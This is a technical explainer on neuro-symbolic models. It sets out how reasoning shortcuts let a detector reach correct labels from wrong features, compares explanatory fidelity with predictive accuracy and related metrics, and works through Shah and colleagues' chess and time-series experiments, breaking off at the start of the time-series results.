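# Explanatory fidelity and predictive accuracy in neuro-symbolic models: why a network can be right for the wrong reasons

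## How a neural network and a symbolic theory are joined

Neuro-symbolic models combine a neural network, which learns from examples, with logical rules, which people usually write by hand. In one common design, the network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into a short list of named properties, and the rules derive a decision from that list. A driving system of this kind can output "stop" together with a reason, such as a red light ahead. Engineers value the reason because they can check it, and they value the rules for keeping decisions within known constraints.

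A model's decision can be right even when the reason for it is false. If a self-driving car's network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, and the rules require a stop for either, the car still stops. Researchers ran into such cases as early as 2018 but developed a formal account of them only some years later, as Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) recount in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

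The rationale for the two-part design dates to 1997, when Stephen Muggleton and Donald Michie proposed a "duality principle" for software that interacts with people. *Neural Feature-Adaptation for Symbolic Predictions Using Pre-Training and Semantic Loss* (Shah, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) quotes the principle, under which such software should have a declarative level, which supports human interaction and easy adaptation, and a procedural level, which computes efficiently and accurately. Muggleton and Michie suggested symbolic logic for the declarative level but left open how the procedural level should adapt to a theory supplied from above. Here, the neural network performs that adaptation.

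### From raw input to label

The *feature detector*, a neural network, maps the raw input recorded by the sensors to *features*. Features are symbolic properties, such as which piece stands on a square of a chessboard. The *symbolic theory*, a fixed set of logical rules, then infers a label from the features. Many papers call features "concepts", the feature detector a "concept extractor", and the theory "prior knowledge" or simply K.

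Marconato and colleagues use the example of a dashcam image and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go", simplified from a task in the driving dataset BDD-OIA. For one image, the detector might output a probability of 0.9 for red light and 0.2 for pedestrian. The theory contains nothing about pixels and only specifies which combinations of feature values lead to which label. "Stop" follows from a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both together, and "go" follows only when neither is present. A combination that suffices for a label is called a *conjunct*, so "stop" has three conjuncts and "go" has one.

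Other theories are much larger. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, Tsamoura and Michael (2020) tested their NeuroLog system on a chess variant with a 3 × 3 board, a black king and two white pieces. For each square, their example detector has one output for "empty" and seven for the possible pieces, which makes 72 outputs in all. The theory infers from these outputs whether the black king is safe, stalemated or mated.

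The theory is fixed, so training adjusts only the detector. Builders could do this directly by marking every pedestrian and red light in thousands of images and training the network on those marks. They seldom do, because labeling features takes more work. A chess position needs one label for its status but nine for its squares. The labeling may also have to be redone when the equipment changes. Shah and colleagues give the example of a heart arrhythmia that has the same clinical explanation everywhere, although the raw recordings vary between hospitals.

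Most of these models learn from labels alone. When Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced the system *DeepProbLog*, they trained a digit classifier on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The classifier's outputs were latent, meaning that the training signal reached them only through the arithmetic.

### Abduction and the semantic loss

A label can train the detector only if it is translated into constraints on the features. *Abduction* does this by working backwards from the label to the feature combinations that would explain it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) takes the term from the philosopher Charles S. Peirce and gives the example of wet shoes, which suggest wet grass, which in turn suggests rain last night or a sprinkler. Both explanations remain possible until someone learns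 that it did not rain.

Abduction from "go" gives one answer, no pedestrian and no red light, while abduction from "stop" gives three. An image labelled "go" therefore determines both features, but an image labelled "stop" establishes only that at least one is present. NeuroLog joins all the answers with "or" and trains the network to satisfy the resulting formula. Gradient-based training normally requires differentiable (smooth) functions, but Tsamoura and Michael point out that the theory itself need not be differentiable, because training uses only the list of answers, which a program can compute once and store.

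The *semantic loss* turns the list into a number that training can reduce. It is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the detector gives to feature combinations consistent with the label:

$$L = -\log \sum_{c\ \text{consistent with}\ y}\ \prod_{i:\,c_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,c_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

Here y is the label, c is a combination of feature values, and p_i is the detector's probability that feature i is present. Multiplying the probabilities treats the features as independent given the input. The full calculation for the dashcam image follows, along with the same calculation for a detector with the two probabilities swapped.

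| Red light | Pedestrian | Label | Red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2 | Red light 0.2, pedestrian 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | stop | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| yes | yes | stop | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| no | no | go | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92 in both columns, so the loss is −ln 0.92, or 0.083, in both. It is quicker to get the total by subtracting from 1 the probability that neither feature is present, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The loss depends on the picture only through the detector's probabilities, so it is 0.083 whether the camera recorded a red light or a pedestrian. The training signal is therefore the same for both detectors, even though one of them is badly wrong about the scene.

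Training can even reinforce a mistake. When the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, a small increase in the red-light probability reduces the loss eight times as much as an equal increase in the pedestrian probability. Manhaeve and colleagues work through a coin game with the same two probabilities, in which the player wins if either coin shows heads or if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The gradient of the winning probability is 0.4 for the coin at 0.9 and 0.05 for the coin at 0.2, again a ratio of eight to one. Gradient descent thus favours whichever feature already has the higher probability. If the picture shows a pedestrian and no red light, the update mostly raises the incorrect red-light probability.

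Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. They derived it from a set of axioms and proved that it is the only function that satisfies them, up to a constant factor. As a result, any definite combination that satisfies the rule has a loss of exactly zero. A network that predicts "red light, no pedestrian" with full confidence therefore has zero loss on every "stop" image, including those that show only a pedestrian.

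Their own image-classification experiments avoided this problem because the semantic loss supplemented direct labels for the network's outputs. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, a purely supervised network reached 78.46 percent accuracy. Adding the semantic loss for the rule "exactly one class is true" raised that to 98.38 percent. The 100 labels tied each output to its digit, whereas a detector that learns only from "stop" and "go" has no labels for its own outputs.

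### Four families of models

Model designs differ in where the theory acts. Marconato and colleagues describe four families that research on false explanations has studied most.

Probabilistic-logic models apply the theory to the network's outputs both in training and in use. DeepProbLog extends the logic programming language ProbLog so that the network's outputs serve as probabilities of logical facts. It calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of features under which the label holds, which gives 0.92 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go" in the example. Training on labels maximises the logarithm of that sum for the given label. A label that contradicts the theory has probability zero. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact circuit to keep the sum manageable.

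Semantic-loss models can work without the theory after training. The network outputs both the features and the label, and the loss penalises inconsistent pairs. Prediction then takes little compute because the network produces the label without applying the rules, but its output may break them. NeuroLog is a hybrid that trains with a semantic loss but still uses the theory to infer the label. Neither arrangement produces a better detector than the other. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer has the same effect on the network as the semantic loss.

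Fuzzy-logic models replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues turn each logical connective into arithmetic, and their "or" is a + b − ab. For the dashcam image that gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. Training reduces the distance from full truth, here 0.08. The fuzzy and probabilistic results match for this simple rule, but not in general. For example, "red light or red light" means the same as "red light", but the fuzzy formula gives 0.99 for it instead of 0.9. People who build fuzzy-logic models therefore have to be careful how they phrase the rules, which is unnecessary with the semantic loss.

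Abductive learning uses the label to create stand-in labels for the features. Dai and colleagues modelled it on the way Charles Bowditch deciphered Mayan number signs, by guessing readings and checking them against calendar arithmetic. The procedure takes the detector's most likely combination, which in the example is "red light, no pedestrian", and checks whether it yields the observed label. Because it does, the combination becomes the target for the next round of training. If the detector had found neither object in a "stop" image, the procedure would have had to revise the guess, and "red light only" and "pedestrian only" are equally close to it. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes how a wrong choice supplies false labels, which later rounds can reinforce.

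Tsamoura and Michael object to picking one explanation because they think it gives the network lopsided feedback. In their experiments, NeuroLog, which uses every explanation, was more accurate. But using every explanation removes only the arbitrary choice. The sum is still 0.92 for both detectors in the table, so the explanation that training settles on may depend on things unrelated to the scene. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, found that ordinary training with SGD and with Adam, two standard methods for updating a network's weights, led to different explanations of the same labels.

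Switching families changes how much computation the model needs and what is guaranteed about its output, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Once the detector is fully confident in one combination, all four families output a label that agrees with the theory, and "stop" agrees with both "pedestrian" and "red light".

### Reasoning shortcuts

Now suppose the detector makes this exchange systematically, outputting "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light. It gets every label right, on new images as well as on the training set. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of features to inputs that still yields the right labels under the theory. The term refers to a pattern across the data, not an isolated misreading. The same rule permits other shortcuts. For example, a detector could output "red light" whenever either object is present and never output "pedestrian".

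Marconato and colleagues name two conditions that together produce reasoning shortcuts: the theory lets the correct label follow from wrong features, and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment. The driving rule is correct, but its two features are interchangeable, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this sort. Both shortcuts in the driving example would remain even if the training set had flawless labels and every combination of pedestrians and red lights.

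A rule can be ambiguous even without an "or". Suppose a model for adding digits trains on just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. A detector that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1 gets both sums right even though it misreads every digit.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) summarises as how an AI system's internal representations can have meaning independently of how people interpret them. Harnad suggested solving it with a hybrid of symbolic and neural methods. Neuro-symbolic models are hybrids of that kind, but the reasoning shortcut shows that combining the two methods is not enough to ground the symbols. Readers assume that "pedestrian" in a theory refers to people on the road, but it is only a name that a programmer chose. When a model is trained on labels alone, the detector's "pedestrian" output is adjusted only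 to make the final label correct.

Training can also find the intended features, since a correct detector minimises the loss as well as a wrong one. It is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems. Marconato and colleagues list many published cases in which standard training produced shortcuts, including some on autonomous-driving tasks.

They also concede that a shortcut does no harm where the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the rules. That is a narrow use for a model whose main advantage is that it gives people explanations to read. When a pedestrian steps out and the car stops, the affected model outputs a red light as the reason, so an engineer investigating the decision or deciding whether to trust the system starts from a false account. Shah and colleagues therefore score explanations separately from labels, with a measure they call explanatory fidelity.

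The detector may also be reused with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting a detector that swaps pedestrians and red lights in an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with people in the road. Testing the original car's labels would not have revealed the mistake, because it never changed a label there.

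Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians has to take its definition of "pedestrian" from the trained detector. If the detector's "pedestrian" output responds to red lights instead, the proof can be valid and still establish nothing about whether the vehicle stops for people.

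## Measuring whether the explanation is right

An evaluator can measure predictive accuracy with labels alone, but checking an explanation also requires the true features of each test instance. Someone has to annotate those features, or generate the test data from known features, as Shah and colleagues did.

An invented test set of ten dashcam images shows how the measures differ. The theory has three features, red light (R), pedestrian (P) and obstacle (O), and requires a stop if at least one is present. Its full expansion has seven conjuncts for "stop" and one for "go". Detector A reports every pedestrian as a red light and detects an obstacle on one empty road. Detector B consistently swaps red lights and pedestrians.

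| Image | True features | True label | A detects | A's result | B detects | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | go | none | all right | none | all right |
| 2 | none | go | none | all right | none | all right |
| 3 | none | go | O | label wrong | none | all right |
| 4 | R | stop | R | all right | P | only label right |
| 5 | P | stop | R | only label right | R | only label right |
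| 6 | O | stop | O | all right | O | all right |
| 7 | R, P | stop | R | only label right | R, P | all right |
| 8 | R, O | stop | R, O | all right | P, O | only label right |
| 9 | P, O | stop | R, O | only label right | R, O | only label right |
| 10 | R, P, O | stop | R, O | only label right | R, P, O | all right |

### Predictive accuracy and explanatory fidelity

*Predictive accuracy* is the share of instances whose label the model predicts correctly, which is 0.9 for detector A and 1.0 for detector B. *Explanatory fidelity*, as Shah and colleagues define it, is the share of instances for which the conjunct that produced the label is the only one that the detected features make true. For N instances, accuracy P and fidelity E are

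$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i],\qquad E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[T(\hat c_i)=\{k_i\}]$$

Here y_i is the true label, ŷ_i is the predicted label, ĉ_i is the detected combination of features, T(ĉ_i) is the set of conjuncts that ĉ_i makes true, and k_i is the conjunct that actually produced the label. The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise.

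A deterministic theory gives each combination of features exactly one label, so a correct explanation guarantees a correct label. If k_i is the only true conjunct, the theory can infer only k_i's label, y_i. P − E is therefore the share of instances that are labelled correctly for the wrong reason. It is 0.4 for both detectors (0.9 − 0.5 for A and 1.0 − 0.6 for B). Someone reading a single explanation may prefer (P − E)/P, the share of correct labels that come with a wrong reason, which is 44 percent for A and 40 percent for B. In one of Shah and colleagues' chess experiments, P − E was nearly 80 percentage points.

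The subtraction works only if the model infers its label from the same features it reports. Some semantic-loss models break this condition because the network outputs the label separately. Probabilistic models can break it too. For example, a detector might give a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.4 each and rule out an obstacle. The most likely combination is no red light and no pedestrian, but the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If neither is present, the reported features are right and the label is wrong. For such models, an evaluator should count the right and wrong cases directly, as in the table.

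The fidelity score also depends on how the theory is written. If the driving theory consisted of three short rules, one per feature, a perfect detector would make two of them true on image 7 and fail the "only" condition. Conjuncts should therefore be mutually exclusive before anyone computes fidelity. Shah and colleagues' theories meet this requirement because every conjunct specifies a value for every feature.

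### Symbol correctness

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, propose a criterion that does not depend on how the theory is written. They split the detector into a neural network f and a grounding function g, which converts the network's numbers into symbols. The model is *symbol correct* on an input x if

$$g(f(x))=\alpha(x)$$

where α(x) is the true symbolic description of the input. It is *output correct* if the final label is right. When the theory itself is correct, symbol correctness implies output correctness, but the reverse does not hold. Their extreme case is a theory that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. A detector that inverts both bits gets every label right and is never symbol correct.

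Symbol accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model is symbol correct, equals explanatory fidelity when each conjunct specifies every feature. It is therefore 0.5 for detector A and 0.6 for detector B. The two measures can differ when a conjunct leaves a feature unspecified. For example, if a rule requires a stop for a pedestrian whatever else is on the road, a model that detects the pedestrian but misreads an obstacle is symbol incorrect, though its explanation is correct.

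Symbol accuracy also sets a minimum for the detector's label accuracy under other rules on the same inputs. Bembenek and Murray point out that a correct new theory will give the right label wherever the symbols are right. Under the rules of the earlier ambulance example, where only pedestrians and obstacles require a stop, detector A would get seven of the ten labels right and detector B eight, above their minimums of five and six.

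### Feature accuracy and F1

Fidelity counts a partly correct explanation as wrong, and a perfect match becomes harder as the number of features grows. *Feature accuracy* counts each feature separately. Detector A gets 23 of 30 feature values right (77 percent), and detector B gets 22 (73 percent). A has the higher feature accuracy but explains fewer images correctly, because its seven errors are spread over five images while B's eight fall on only four.

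Feature accuracy can also overstate how good a detector is when a feature is rare. Detector A never reports a pedestrian, but it is 60 percent accurate on that feature because six of the ten images contain none. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) used synthetic images with ten yes-or-no features, exactly four of which are present in each image. A detector that reported no features would be 60 percent accurate on that data.

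Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez studied models that learn the step from features to label instead of taking it from a written theory. When they reduced the weight of feature labels in training, the models still predicted the final label nearly perfectly, but their agreement with the true features fell to chance. To rate individual features, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on images that contain the feature and the accuracy on images that do not. Detector A's balanced accuracy for pedestrians is 50 percent, no better than guessing.

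The *F1 score* is a more common remedy. It ignores correctly reported absences:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of times the detector correctly reports the feature, FP is the number of false reports, and FN is the number of misses. Detector A's F1 is 0.80 for red lights, 0 for pedestrians and 0.89 for obstacles, with a mean of 0.56. Detector B's scores, in the same order, are 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.67. The separate scores are more useful than the mean because they show which features to distrust.

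For features with more than two values, such as digits, evaluators usually compute F1 for each value and take the average, known as macro F1. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) reports macro F1 for an addition task in which the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 0.94 but a feature F1 of 0.06.

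An average over training runs can hide large differences between them. Bembenek and Murray trained models to add two handwritten digits, using three training methods and 100 random starting points for each. Label accuracy exceeded symbol accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in seven runs with one method, six with another and none with the third. In the failed runs, the detector read some digits as too high and others as too low by the same amount, so the errors cancelled in about half of the sums. Individual runs are therefore worth reporting. For example, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) counts the runs that reach a feature F1 above 0.85.

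### Confusion matrices and collapse

F1 can show that a detector is bad at pedestrians, but not what it mistakes them for. A *confusion matrix* shows this by counting how often each true value is detected as each possible value. This matrix covers red lights and pedestrians in the ten images, but not obstacles.

| True features | A: none | A: R | A: P | A: R, P | B: none | B: R | B: P | B: R, P |
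|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R, P | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A perfect detector would have counts only on the diagonal. Detector A puts three different situations into a single column, while B has two pairs of images in mirrored positions off the diagonal. Such a matrix is easy to read for a few features but soon becomes hard to read as features are added, because k yes-or-no features have 2^k combinations.

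*Collapse*, which Bortolotti and colleagues introduced, reduces the matrix to one number. It measures how far the detector merges combinations that are really distinct:

$$\text{collapse}=1-\frac{p}{m}$$

Here p is the number of feature combinations that the detector ever outputs, and m is the number possible. With three features, m is eight. Detector A outputs only four combinations (none, R, O, and R with O), so its collapse is 0.5. Detector B outputs all eight, so its collapse is 0, the same as a perfect detector's. Collapse cannot detect a consistent swap, because a swap renames combinations without merging any. Marconato and colleagues give the same warning about a detector that reads 0 as 1 and vice versa.

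A low collapse score can also come from scattered errors, since a combination counts towards p even if the detector outputs it only once. On a task with coloured shapes, Bortolotti and colleagues measured a collapse of 0.00 for Logic Tensor Networks but a feature F1 of only 0.35. Low collapse is therefore weak evidence that the features are right, though high collapse is good evidence of a problem.

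The choice of m needs care when there are many features. The driving dataset BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no features, which allow about 2.1 million combinations, but only 4,572 test images. If m were the number of possible combinations, even a perfect detector would have a collapse above 0.99. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore set m to the number of combinations that appear in the test set's true features, the detector's outputs, or both. The score then depends on which images the test set contains, so collapse scores are comparable only on the same test set. If images 5 and 9 were missing, for example, detector B would output six of eight combinations and its collapse would be 0.25, even though it behaved the same way.

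### Shortcut risk

The measures so far treat a detector's output as definite. *Shortcut risk* also takes its confidence into account. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, define it as the expected loss on the features minus the training loss on the labels. Both are logarithmic losses, so the result is not a difference between error rates. Marconato and colleagues use the expected loss for the labels as well. If an evaluator estimates both terms on the same test set, the difference simplifies to

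$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\ln\frac{q(c_i\mid x_i)}{q(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where q(c_i | x_i) is the probability that the detector gives to the true combination of features, and q(y_i | x_i) is the total for all combinations consistent with the true label. The fraction is the part of the label's probability that rests on the right explanation. In the earlier two-feature example, with 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, it is 0.72/0.92 if the image shows only a red light, which gives a risk of 0.25. If the image shows only a pedestrian, it is 0.02/0.92, and the risk is 3.83. The semantic loss is the same in both cases.

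If each detector gives a probability of 0.9 to every feature value it reports for the ten images, the shortcut risk is 1.50 for detector A and 1.95 for detector B. A detector that reports every value correctly with the same confidence has a risk of 0.19, so a risk above zero can reflect doubt instead of error. Raising B's confidence to 0.99 increases its risk to 3.69, although it makes the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues proved that if the labels allow more than one combination and nothing restricts what the network can learn, the risk can grow without limit while the label loss is zero.

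That sensitivity makes shortcut risk more useful for proving theorems than for reporting results. If we replace the logarithmic losses with a count of wrong combinations and wrong labels, and each conjunct fixes every feature, the difference becomes (1 − E) − (1 − P), which is again accuracy minus fidelity.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Correct detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
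| Explanatory fidelity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Feature accuracy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Mean feature F1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Collapse | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortcut risk at 0.9 confidence | 1.50 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

Predictive accuracy and collapse alone do not distinguish detector B from the correct detector. Fidelity is the natural metric to report with accuracy because it scores whole explanations, which are what users read. Each feature's F1 score and the confusion matrix then help locate the fault.

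### Two meanings of fidelity

Most research on explainable AI uses "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation matches the model. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020), for example, describes it as the accuracy of extracted knowledge relative to the neural network rather than the data. Shah and colleagues instead ask whether the explanation matches the input.

Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, use "fidelity" in the common sense. They explained a network's predictions of whether a molecule causes mutations, for example by saying that the molecule contains a certain group of atoms. A separate tool picked out the atoms and bonds that had most influenced the network, and fidelity was the share of the parts named in the explanation that the tool had also picked. Average fidelity was 0.96 for molecules the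 network classified correctly and still 0.66 for those it wrongly classified as mutagenic, so an explanation can describe a network's reasons well even when the network is wrong.

Many authors call this property *faithfulness*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and note that "fidelity" is often used as a synonym. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reports that others call the same property "correctness" and that it has no universally accepted formal definition. Shanklin and colleagues also showed that two established tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the words an explanation selects are enough to preserve the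 prediction, and the other checks whether deleting those words changes the prediction.

A neuro-symbolic model can score perfectly on faithfulness but poorly on explanatory fidelity. When detector B stops for the pedestrian in image 5, its explanation is "red light". This reports the inference accurately, because the theory derived "stop" from the feature named "red light", but the scene has no red light. B's explanations report the inference accurately for all ten images but describe only six of the scenes correctly.

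The difference matters wherever people act on the stated reason. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to give the principal reasons for the decision. If a neuro-symbolic lending model's detector misread an applicant's record, the model could report exactly what its rules used and still cite a missed payment that never happened.

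## A worked case: chess boards and time series without segmentation

Shah and colleagues' 2022 study of NeuroLog is an early controlled demonstration of the gap between accuracy and fidelity. They took a system that predicted labels well, stopped giving its detector one kind of help, and scored the labels and explanations separately.

The help was *segmentation*, which means cutting the raw input into one piece per feature before it reaches the network. NeuroLog's chess detector receives the board as nine small images, one per square, and classifies them one at a time. Some data cannot be segmented in advance. Shah and colleagues give the example of photographs with objects at random positions and a feature such as "more than a certain number of cars". There is no obvious way to slice the photograph to isolate that feature, so the network has to extract it from the full image.

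Tsamoura, Michael and Hospedales published NeuroLog in the 2021 AAAI proceedings. After training on 3,000 boards, it labeled 94.1 percent of test boards correctly, averaged over ten runs. Giving it the locations of the occupied squares made no real difference (93.9 percent). An abductive-learning system, which trains on one explanation at a time, scored 0.3 percent without those locations and 44.3 percent with them. These scores cover only the labels, so they don't show how well the detector identified the pieces.

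*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) extends NeuroLog so that it also learns its rules. The extended system still uses segmentation, passing each of the eight digit images in an input through the network separately.

### The two test domains

The boards come from NeuroLog's 3 × 3 chess variant, and each has a black king and two white pieces of different types. A handwritten digit shows what is on each square: 0 is an empty square, 1 is the black king, and 2 to 7 are the white rook, bishop, knight, king, pawn and queen. Each digit image is 28 × 28 pixels, so the full board is 84 × 84. The three labels are "safe" (the black king has a valid move), "draw" and "mate". Shah and colleagues trained on 9,000 boards and tested on 2,000 drawn at random from the original test data.

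The theory also includes legality rules, such as one that forbids the two kings from attacking each other. The three pieces can be placed in 7,560 ways, and 1,400 of these put the kings on adjacent squares, which leaves 6,160 legal boards. Each legal board is a separate conjunct that fixes all nine squares. A detector with eight options per square could output about 134 million combinations, so an arbitrary output would almost always be illegal. If the detected board matches no legal board, the model's prediction is invalid.

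The time series are simulated. Each one consists of three shapes joined together, each 50 time steps long, with a little random noise added. The nine shapes include a triangle, a semicircle and a square wave. Shah and colleagues split them at random into three sets of three and gave each feature one set, so the detector chooses among three shapes for each feature and only 27 combinations are possible.

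The theories for the time series were also drawn at random. Each has four classes, A to D, with five to eight conjuncts per class. In a smaller example from the paper, a series belongs to class B if it consists of a square wave, a quadrant and a W-wave, or of a semicircle, a blank stretch and a quatrefoil. The model picks the most probable conjunct in the theory and predicts that conjunct's class.

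### Three training conditions

Without segmentation, one network takes the entire board or series and outputs all the features together, instead of classifying each square or shape separately. Shah and colleagues trained this unsegmented detector in two ways. The *uninformed* detector started from random weights and learned only from labels, through the semantic loss. The *pre-trained* detector first learned from feature labels that contained deliberate errors, then continued with the semantic loss. The errors simulate those of an automatic labelling tool or a detector built for different equipment.

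A corruption rate, α, set the amount of error. In chess, each piece's type, row and column had probability α of changing to a different random value. In the time series, each shape had the same probability of changing to one of the other two in its set.

A given corruption rate affects a larger share of chess boards than of time series, because a board has nine possible changes and a series has three shapes to change. If the changes are independent, 39 percent of boards keep a fully correct description at a rate of 0.1 and 4 percent do at 0.3, compared with 73 and 34 percent of series. The paper's appendix describes a milder procedure for the time series, which changes all three shapes in a share α of the series and none in the rest. That would leave 90 and 70 percent of the series fully correct.

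### Chess: right labels from wrong boards

The chess results are means over five runs, in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is (P − E)/P, calculated from the means.

| Detector | Predictive accuracy | Explanatory fidelity | Correct labels that rest on wrong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented | 95.41 (0.66) | 94.67 (0.69) | 0.8 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.1 | 84.71 (1.34) | 62.71 (3.80) | 26.0 |
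| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.2 | 80.31 (1.67) | 48.12 (5.07) | 40.1 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.3 | 78.79 (2.68) | 43.32 (4.17) | 45.0 |
| Unsegmented, uninformed | 79.88 (1.57) | 0.10 (0.13) | 99.9 |

The uninformed model labelled about four in five boards correctly, but its detector identified the whole position on only two in 2,000. The model therefore derived almost every correct label from a misidentified position.

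This does not show up in accuracy. The uninformed model is 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the one pre-trained at a corruption rate of 0.3, a difference smaller than either model's standard deviation. But the pre-trained model's fidelity is 43 points higher. Someone choosing between them on accuracy would have no good reason to prefer the pre-trained model, even though its explanations are right far more often.

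Shah and colleagues attribute the result to how the semantic loss treats conjuncts. Without prior information about the features, training can settle on arbitrary conjuncts that belong to the right class. An earlier example from Tsamoura and Michael shows how many boards can fit one label. Their board, labelled "safe", has a white queen and a white bishop in two corners and the black king on the far edge. Abduction from "safe" returns this board, but also boards with a rook and a knight in place of the queen and bishop, boards with the black king elsewhere, and boards with pieces on other squares.

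The segmented detector learns from the same labels and the same list of explanations, so the difference must lie in what each network is able to represent. The segmented detector applies one classifier to all nine squares. If it misreads the digit 2, it does so wherever a 2 appears, and the theory can then expose the error:

- Reading 0 as a piece would put that piece on six squares at once, which is illegal.
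- Only the black king appears on every board, so reading any other piece as the black king would leave some boards without one.
- Only the white king never stands next to the black king, so reading another white piece as the white king would make some boards illegal.
- The other five white pieces attack different squares, so exchanging them would change the labels of some boards.

If the training data cover the legal boards, the correct reading is therefore the only one that gets every label right. This doesn't hold for a network that takes the whole board as input, because it can read a 2 differently depending on what else is on the board. It can read any safe board as any other safe board and still get the label right.

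Marconato and colleagues describe the same benefit for digit addition. A network that processes both digits together may swap them, because the sum stays the same. Processing each digit separately prevents the swap, but they note that this requires a way to isolate the part of the input that holds each object.

Feature scores show how the unsegmented detectors went wrong. The rows are the nine squares, and the values are mean F1 scores.

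| Square | Segmented | Pre-trained, α = 0.1 | Pre-trained, α = 0.2 | Pre-trained, α = 0.3 | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
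| 8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The pre-trained detectors score much better on F1 than on fidelity. At a corruption rate of 0.1, their mean F1 is 0.948, but only 63 percent of explanations are right, because an explanation counts as right only if all nine squares are correct. If errors on different squares were independent and F1 were the chance of getting a square right, the expected fidelity would be 0.948 to the ninth power, or about 62 percent. The same rough calculation gives 50 percent at a rate of 0.2 and 38 percent at 0.3, compared with measured values of 48 and 43 percent. The pre-trained detectors' errors are mostly limited to one or two squares, while the uninformed detector gets most of the board wrong.

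Pre-training helps even though only 4 percent of the boards have correct descriptions. The errors are random, so no particular wrong board becomes common. At a rate of 0.3, a piece keeps its type and its square with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. The corrupted label for that square is most often "empty", but the right piece is still far more common than any other piece. The theory used in the semantic loss rules out boards with missing pieces, so the true board should usually have the highest probability among the legal ones. This would fit Shah and colleagues' finding that training with the semantic loss after pre-training raised fidelity more in chess than in the time series.

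### Time series: a smaller gap

For the time series, Shah and colleagues also tried corruption rates up to 0.6.

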